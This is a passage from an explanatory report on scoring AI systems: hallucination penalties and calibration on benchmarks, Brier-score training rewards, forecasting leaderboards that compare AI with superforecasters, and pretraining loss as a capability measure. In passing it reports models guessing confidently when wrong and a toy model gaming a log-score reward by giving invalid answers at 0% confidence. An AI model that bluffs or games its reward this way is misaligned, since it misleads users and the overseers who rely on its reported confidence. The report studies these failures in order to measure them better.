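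With t = 0.5, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −51, where 100 is perfect. Any threshold above about 4% reverses their order. Both models score below a program that always says "I don't know", but neither was told about a penalty, and they might have abstained more if they had been.

### Choosing a threshold and getting people to use it

The choice of threshold can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 60 and gets 57 right. At t = 0.5, where each wrong answer loses 1 point, the first model leads by 60 points to 54. At t = 0.75, where each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second leads by 48 to 20. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between a medical question and a pub quiz, but they argue that even an arbitrary or random threshold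 is fair if the instructions state it, because a good model can adjust. Without a stated threshold, no imperfect model can be best for everyone.

That reply assumes models can follow the instruction. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The paper leaves open whether existing models would adjust to a stated threshold t, but explains how to check. At t = 0.9, at least 90% of the answers a model gives should be right, and it should answer fewer questions as t rises.

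People also disagree about what to penalize. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on what a hallucination is. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date and one that is entirely invented would both count as errors.

Adoption is the hardest problem. Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. They propose changing how the benchmarks developers already use are scored, since one more specialist test would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. But they don't explain why a developer whose model leads under the old scoring would support the change. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and a year later the company's headline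 reports for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still had no calibration score.

### What happened to earlier calibration scores

Leaderboards have tried to report confidence before. In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford released HELM, a broad evaluation of language models that measured calibration alongside accuracy as one of seven criteria. The relationship between the two depended on the questions, with the more accurate models worse calibrated on one set and better calibrated on another.

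HELM's method for grading confidence needed the probability a model gives each possible answer, which many commercial services don't disclose. Later editions of HELM dropped this measure from their main results. HELM Capabilities, released in 2025, ranks models by their average score on five benchmarks, all among the ten that Kalai and colleagues checked.

The GPT-4 report plots the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterward. Pretraining uses the log score, which rewards good probabilities, while post-training mostly rewarded answers that people liked. The result is consistent with the view that the choice of reward affects calibration, but it covers only one model on one test.

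Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, avoids the problem of hidden probabilities by having the model state its confidence as a percentage. It reports a calibration error next to each accuracy score. The early results were very poor. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right, with a calibration error of around 90 percentage points, which means it was nearly certain of its answers even though most were wrong.

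Developers quote accuracy and leave out calibration error, at least in the headline reports counted earlier. Independent testers do much the same. The Intelligence Index, for example, uses a revised version of the exam, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its scoring as checking whether each answer matches the reference.

### The Omniscience index

Artificial Analysis does penalize wrong answers on its own test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues, introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on topics including law, health and software. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, which is the threshold rule at t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right.

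Only three models scored above zero on *AA-Omniscience* when it launched in November 2025, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. By fall 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis.

Much of this progress came from models answering more questions correctly rather than guessing less often. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of questions right and had a net score of 43, which implies it got about 24% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 73%, between those of Grok 4 and GPT-5 a year earlier.

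Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public and corrected faulty ones, so the scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached their scores.

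| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is far better at abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 44 and Fable about 2. The GPT-6.2 models look more like Fable. Artificial Analysis found that Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%, and that Sol's rate was 55%.

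The hallucination rate is misleading by itself. On the old version, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Any model could get a rate of zero by refusing every question, while a model that got 90% right and the other 10% wrong would have a rate of 100%.

Instead of the net score, the Intelligence Index uses accuracy, which counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate, which counts for 5%. On the figures above, Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points and Fable about 8.4, so declining to answer instead of guessing wrong can noticeably improve a model's place in a close ranking. But the formula can also lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable correctly answered one more that it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22 out of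 32 to 22 out of 31. Its total from the two parts would fall slightly, from 8.36 to 8.35, while its net score would rise by one point, as it should.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

A benchmark measures a finished model, but a developer can also put a scoring rule into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, has the model state a confidence q along with each answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward is

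correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. A model that says 70% gets 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If 70% is its true chance of being right, it expects 0.49, and no other stated confidence does better.

This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiplying that rule's scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If a model answers whenever q is above the threshold, its average rescaled score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the reward above. Training a model on this reward is therefore like training it for every threshold at once.

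With the Brier score as the penalty, a model that reports its true chance p of being right expects a reward of p², so it still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. The log score lacks this property. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt would earn 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31, on average under the log score, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero. In a toy experiment, the model trained with the log score learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. It had perfect calibration but no right answers. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

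In the main experiments, the team compared this reward with ordinary right-or-wrong reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy was nearly the same, about 62% with the new reward and 63% without it. The ordinary model's calibration error was much higher, about 0.37 compared with 0.03, because it claimed to be certain almost every time. This is better evidence for the argument about incentives than the GPT-4 plot, since the two models differed only in their reward.

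The benefit shrank on unfamiliar questions. On datasets unlike the training data, calibration error averaged about 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 without it, and accuracy was slightly higher with the new reward. An error of 21 percentage points is still too large to rely on the stated confidence for risky decisions. Later work has tried simpler rewards. *TruthRL* (2025), from researchers at Meta, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, and also produced fewer false answers than training that scored answers only as right or wrong.

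### Whether candor favors non-agentic designs

So far, these metrics have mostly measured how readily ordinary commercial models admit ignorance. Developers also sell the leading models on Omniscience as agents. Admitting ignorance may not take much ability. OpenAI points out that a small model that can't understand Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

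Training with a scoring rule doesn't turn a model into LawZero's Predictor. On a fixed set of questions, the model's answers can't change the truth, so the reward doesn't favor self-fulfilling predictions. But the training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people with goals, and nothing in the reward removes those goals.

Still, a non-agentic system could enter such a test easily. The Predictor could help choose among a language model's proposed answers, as it would among patches, and a short program could abstain whenever the best answer's probability was below t. Unlike OSWorld, the test wouldn't require the system to act between the question and the answer.

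The larger opportunity may be on agent benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues want stated thresholds on SWE-bench too, which would change how a predictor that chooses among patches can affect the score. In the earlier leap-day example, the best of five patches had a 62% chance of passing, and only the ranking of the patches affected the score. At t = 0.75, submitting that patch would lose 0.52 points on average, so a predictor with accurate probabilities would raise the score by withholding it.

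## Forecasting leaderboards and what they reward

Forecasting looks like a natural test for non-agentic designs because the answer is a probability that a proper scoring rule can grade, and no model can have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Two public competitions, ForecastBench and FutureEval, test AI systems this way. Both attract plenty of entries, but most of the top systems search the web, break questions into parts or combine several models.

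### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench since 2024. It releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks, and its software updates the scores each night as outcomes become known. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describes the design.

Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures from Wikipedia and from databases of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of these was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

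Market questions and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score, although far more dataset questions have resolved. In the human experts' score, 57 market questions count as much as 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight.

There are two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard is for language models without search, fine-tuning or other help. The Tournament leaderboard allows anything, including web searches and combinations of models. For each market question, its entrants also see the probability that the market or platform gave the event about ten days before forecasts are due. New systems join the leaderboards 50 days after their first forecasts, when enough questions have resolved to give a fairly stable score.

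Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for difficulty. On the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market price implies an 80% chance of an event, a system forecasts 90%, and the event happens. The system's Brier score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. Lower is better, and zero means the system did as well as the market.

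Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model is used to estimate their difficulty. It treats each score as the sum of a term for the forecaster and a term for the question, and estimates both from all the results. If everyone who answered a question did 0.1 worse on it than they usually do, the model attributes the 0.1 to the question. This makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered none of the same questions, as long as other forecasters share questions with both. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

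### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute replaced the adjusted Brier score on its leaderboard with a number that it considers easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives an index of 100. The best AI systems at the time had a Brier score of 0.103, which gives the published index of 67.9. The human experts' 0.086 gives 70.7, which differs from the published 70.6 only through rounding. An index of 70.6 doesn't mean a forecaster was right 70.6% of the time. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51.

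The square root in the index changes forecasters' incentives. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that with a single question the index reduces to absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed, and Kučinskas and colleagues added a correction to the post.

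Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. On a single question, reporting 70% gives an expected index of 58, while reporting 100% gives an expected index of 70. Over 100 such independent questions, the average Brier score varies much less, so the forecaster maximizes the expected index by reporting about 70.2% on each. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore negligible on a leaderboard with hundreds of questions, but it could matter for someone who used the index to judge a handful of forecasts.

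Index values from different dates are also hard to compare, as Dominus (2026) shows in *The Copier Line*. Adjusted scores can be negative, so ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the question pool before taking the square root. On market questions, the human experts' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts date from July 2024 and never changed. The index fell because the average difficulty rose by 37%, to 0.0769. Adding that to the experts' adjusted score of −0.0173 gives 0.0596, from which the August index is calculated.

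### From a human lead to statistical parity

The human experts in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) are 39 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered questions in July 2024 and beat the best language model on the 200 questions used for the comparison (p < 0.001). The median forecast from members of the public came second, ahead of every model.

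By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd place. The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The best model scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute then opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two xAI systems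 had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

A high p-value means that the data don't show a difference, and with only 57 market questions on the human side, a moderate difference could easily be missed. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison is a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It adds that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap enough that the results suggest parity more than an AI lead. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with questions answered with a range of values instead of yes or no.

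### Metaculus's tournaments against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a competition in which AI systems, or bots, face current human opponents. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions for $50,000 in prizes. Some questions were yes-or-no, some had several options, and others required a probability distribution over a number, such as Tesla's deliveries that quarter. Each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half.

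Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and selects for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots couldn't see any of this. For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score on each question is

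100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 80% and the event happens, the bots score −29. If it doesn't happen, they score +69.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
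| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, except the interval, which follows approximately from the reported p-value of 0.935. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is less than 1%.

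Individual Pros kept a clearer lead over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Combining bots helps only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

The format also gave bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. On some numeric questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, bot makers submitted distributions with a spike at each whole number and nothing in between. This raised their scores, and people who had to draw their forecasts on a screen couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to another format when it found them.

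### Whether the human comparison is fair

The most persistent critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with forecasts made in 2024 by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. The company cites earlier experiments in which teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers can now study the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters.

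These are good reasons to distrust a precise ranking on ForecastBench. But FutureEval uses new questions and current professionals who can share their reasoning, and the gap between humans and AI nearly disappeared there too. *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every season "by a large margin", which was fair through mid-2025 but doesn't describe either season of 2026. Its remaining objection is that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, so the results may not carry over to forecasts several years ahead.

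Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment as much as the institute suggests. The institute's examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a system could forecast mainly from climate data.

### How much of the score comes from the market price

Entrants can do well on market questions by repeating the price they see. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

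Dominus examined 423,396 resolved forecasts to see how many systems added any information beyond the market price. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 entries with enough data had done significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that had done significantly better.

Dominus describes this as doing worse than the price the entrants saw, but the test is somewhat harder, because ForecastBench calculates difficulty from the price on the day forecasts are due, which is more accurate than the ten-day-old price in the prompt. The result is similar with the older price, though. An entrant who submitted that price unchanged on every question would have a market index of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

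Cassi's system was 5.67 points above this copying score, and the superforecasters were 4.67 points above it. Tested individually, both did significantly better than the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them individually is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis.

The institute also runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Without the price, their median market index was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price. Seeing the price raised the median by 16.6 points, nearly three times as many as Cassi's system added to the price.

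Two forecasters who read the same news can reach the same number, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little room to improve on it.

Other evidence on whether AI systems can beat markets is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, covers 25 ForecastBench rounds and finds no improvement with scale, though systems that did their own research did modestly better. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions and found that it matched the market but couldn't tell where the market was wrong. But *The AI Superforecasters Are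 Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Such stories are weak evidence, since people who lost money are less likely to tell theirs.

Market prices make it harder to compare system designs because they reflect the work of many other forecasters. A system that reads evidence badly but copies prices well can outrank one that reasons well without them. Dominus suggests showing on the leaderboard the score a system would get by only copying prices, so that readers can see how much each entrant adds.

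### What the leading forecasters do

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes the two AI systems that shared second place on ForecastBench in early 2026. Cassi's system broke each question into sub-questions, wrote search queries, retrieved recent articles and filtered out irrelevant ones. Two models, o3 and GPT-5, made forecasts, and another model reviewed their reasoning and produced the final number. If that number was far from the market price, a model could revise it. This revision step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the system's remaining distance from the superforecasters.

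xAI's method was much simpler. It gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question and tools for searching the web and running code, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Bastani and colleagues call this a minimal approach, but it seems to have given the model more control than Cassi's did. As described, Cassi's program fixed the order of the steps, while Grok could decide what to look up next and when to stop. In the terms used for software repair, Cassi's system was closer to Agentless and xAI's was closer to an agent. They tied.

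Later systems are more elaborate. Torchcast, whose entries held the top three places on a preliminary ForecastBench leaderboard in July, describes its system as a multi-agent architecture. The winner of FutureEval's spring season runs several research services in parallel and can use a web browser to check the pages that will settle a question.

FutureEval offers a rough measure of how much this helps, because Metaculus enters its own simple bots. Most of them run a single news search, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, and combine five forecasts from one model. Metaculus calls this a non-agentic baseline. The best of these bots came first in early 2025, second of 96 the next quarter, 14th of 134 in the fall, and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

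Metaculus attributes the decline to better harnesses, but some of it has other causes. The field grew, and 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are both just outside the top 10%. The best simple bot in the spring also used an older model, GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten top outside teams that answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Metaculus kept its bots unchanged during the season, but other teams could switch to newer models.

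Comparing bots that run the same model gives a cleaner measure of the harness's effect. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in fall 2025 the top five bots running GPT-5 in a fuller harness beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good harness is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. This is probably an overestimate, because luck as well as skill will have made those five bots the top scorers out of many.

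Nobody knows which parts of a harness matter most. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared the spring bots' scores with their makers' survey answers. Bots that researched sub-questions, scraped websites or checked similar markets tended to do better, but none of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant link to scores after correction. The evidence for search in general is stronger. Metaculus cites experiments in which repeated searches that respond to earlier results beat a single retrieval, and a live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high.

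### What this means for non-agentic designs

So far, these leaderboards haven't favored designs like LawZero's Predictor, even though entrants only have to submit forecasts. LawZero could enter the Predictor in ForecastBench directly. If separate code ran its searches, the system would be a fixed pipeline like Metaculus's simple bots, and it would probably need better judgment to make up for weaker research.

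A good result wouldn't show that a system was non-agentic, because the leaderboards don't separate entries by what controls the search. The leading forecasters mostly use commercial models that developers have also trained to act as agents. If a laboratory only wanted to top ForecastBench, the results so far would encourage it to build a better research agent.

The history of FutureEval supports this concern about premise 5. A simple bot could win in early 2025, but outside teams have since put their effort into harnesses and overtaken it. Fixed pipelines for software repair had fallen behind in much the same way. The competition increased work on prediction, including by hobbyists, who built seven of the top ten bots in the spring, but it didn't direct that work toward systems that only predict.

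Still, competition on forecasting could be safer than competition on computer use, even if agents win, because an agent that can only read web pages has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change a company's servers. This advantage shrinks as developers give forecasting agents tools for running code or operating a browser.

### A track with fixed evidence and no tools

A leaderboard could test judgment separately from research by giving every entrant the same evidence. For each question, the organizers would publish a packet of documents, and each system would return a probability without searching, running code or contacting other systems.

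Suppose the best evidence about a local election is a poll in a small newspaper. On an open leaderboard, where forecasters search for their own information, a mediocre forecaster that finds the poll can beat an excellent one that doesn't. If both receive the poll, the one that better judges how much to trust it should score higher.

ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard doesn't allow tools or supply news, so it partly tests what a model remembers from training. That helps explain the score of 51.5 on market questions without prices. The institute plans to retire this leaderboard, according to Dominus. Bastani and colleagues had already warned that the two leaderboards would become harder to tell apart if models began searching for information without being told to.

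Metaculus's simple bots are closer to the fixed-evidence format, since most of them use the same prompt and news service. Their results suggest that a system can improve without taking more actions. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting did better in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference, the chance of this would be one in 256, assuming the pairs are independent. GPT-5.1 improved from 4.6 to 11.3 points, a larger gain than some full harnesses provided.

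Such a track would need several rules to work as intended.

- The packets should leave out market prices, or the organizers should report how much each entrant improves on them.
- Entrants should commit to their forecasts before the outcome is known. Old packets would be unsafe for new models, which may have learned the outcomes in training. Metaculus cites research in which telling models to ignore what they knew didn't solve this problem.
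- The organizers should run the systems themselves or otherwise check that nobody uses tools.
- They should limit how many model calls an entry can make, since a developer could otherwise build an elaborate pipeline that works entirely within the packet.

Choosing the documents would still be a form of research, and a careless choice could favor some entrants. The organizers could have one search agent assemble all the packets, so that any bias in the selection would at least be the same for everyone.

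A fixed-evidence track would remove the advantage of an agentic harness but not of an agentic model. A commercial model could enter with its tools switched off, and might well win. But LawZero could compare its Predictor with the best commercial models on the task it is built for, without first building a competitive research system. It could also learn whether any shortfall came from poor judgment or poor evidence. Customers who want the most accurate forecast would still care more about the open leaderboard, so the fixed-evidence track would need a sponsor who wants to measure judgment separately from evidence gathering.

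### Conditional and causal forecasts

Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions decision-makers care about. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which is a stronger claim than the institute's own caveats support. But Alexander adds that they do less well on some other kinds. In summer 2026, for example, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

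A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. They are preparing a new benchmark, with results due within a few months.

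A causal forecast predicts what difference an action would make, and even a perfect conditional forecast can get this wrong. Suppose someone records 1,000 games in which a player can build walls around a city. Enemies threaten the city in 200 of the games. Players build walls in 160 of those games, but in only 40 of the other 800. A threatened city falls 40% of the time with walls and 60% without them, and an unthreatened city never falls.

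| | City falls with walls | City falls without walls |
|---|---|---|
| In games where players chose | 32% | 3% |
| If every player had to follow the rule | 8% | 12% |

The second row shows that walls reduce the risk by a third. They look very harmful in the first row because players mostly build them when they are in danger. In the real world nobody can replay events with and without the walls, so there is no outcome to score the causal forecast against.

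The institute's researchers plan to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times, which gives them the actual distribution of outcomes for each choice. They can compare an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with these outcomes. Predicting a game is easier than predicting the world, but Alexander suggests the differences between the three kinds of forecast might be similar in both.

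This test could suit non-agentic designs better than the current leaderboards do. The saved game could be the fixed evidence, and a system would only have to return probabilities, not play the game. Organizers would need to bar tools, since an agent with a copy of *Freeciv* could run the replays itself. The test would also measure the kind of causal estimate that LawZero's guardrail depends on.

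## Pretraining loss as a shared measure of capability

Pretraining scores a language model on how well it predicts each piece of text it reads, whereas a forecasting leaderboard scores a system on a few hundred probabilities. Developers measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on with a number called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, but they rarely publish the results. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own record and proposed that developers use this number to compare models and set limits on them.

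### From the log score to log-perplexity

Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the tokens in the text.

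Suppose a text begins "Tomorrow we expect" and continues with three tokens.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| light | 10% | 2.30 |
| rain | 80% | 0.22 |
| overnight | 50% | 0.69 |

The average loss is 1.07, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to this power, about 2.9, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. When the model predicts "rain," it receives the actual preceding word, "light," even though it gave that word a low probability. One bad prediction therefore doesn't affect the next, whereas an agent that clicks the wrong button has to continue from the result.

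The log score is strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected log-perplexity only by assigning every possible next token its true probability. The predictions can't change the text, which already exists, and the score doesn't reward any outcome in the world. In this respect, log-perplexity is close to what LawZero wants for training its Predictor.

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people write, which can differ from what is true. If 30% of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney," the best-scoring model gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%, although the capital is Canberra. LawZero's contextualization is meant to separate what people write from what is true, but log-perplexity wouldn't show whether it had worked.

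### OpenAI's published losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly put it to use. A predictor is equivalent to a compressor. A token that the model gives a 50% chance takes about one bit to store, and a token with a 12.5% chance takes about three, so better predictions produce smaller files.

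OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" post gives the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which was kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and later models have scored below 0.8. By Raschka's definition, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 45%.

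These changes look small for models that differ so much in ability. One reason is that part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of two equally good variable names a programmer will choose. Nobody knows how large that part is for OpenAI's code, but if it were 0.5, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would reduce the total loss by only 16% and the avoidable part by 37%.

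Pachocki reports that a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Unlike the reported observation, this forecast is an extrapolation with little evidence to support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

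### How to read the acceleration in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the fit placed in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

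Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit and discuss what further data would help explain the break. With so few models, one unusual result can noticeably change a slope. Loss also fell unevenly along the earlier line. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that it then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

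In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, with much more computing power than its previous models had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep slope is partly a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating it would overstate future progress. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

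The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that newer models do better on code because developers now train them on more of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models.

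Broader measures of capability, including Epoch's index, don't show the same break. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model taking a benchmark can write out its reasoning before it answers, but log-perplexity scores each prediction without that help, so the two measures don't necessarily improve by the same amount. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual reports.

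### Why developers' scores aren't directly comparable

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same 400-character passage equally well, with log scores that total 90 for each. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second's splits it into 80 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.225 for both.

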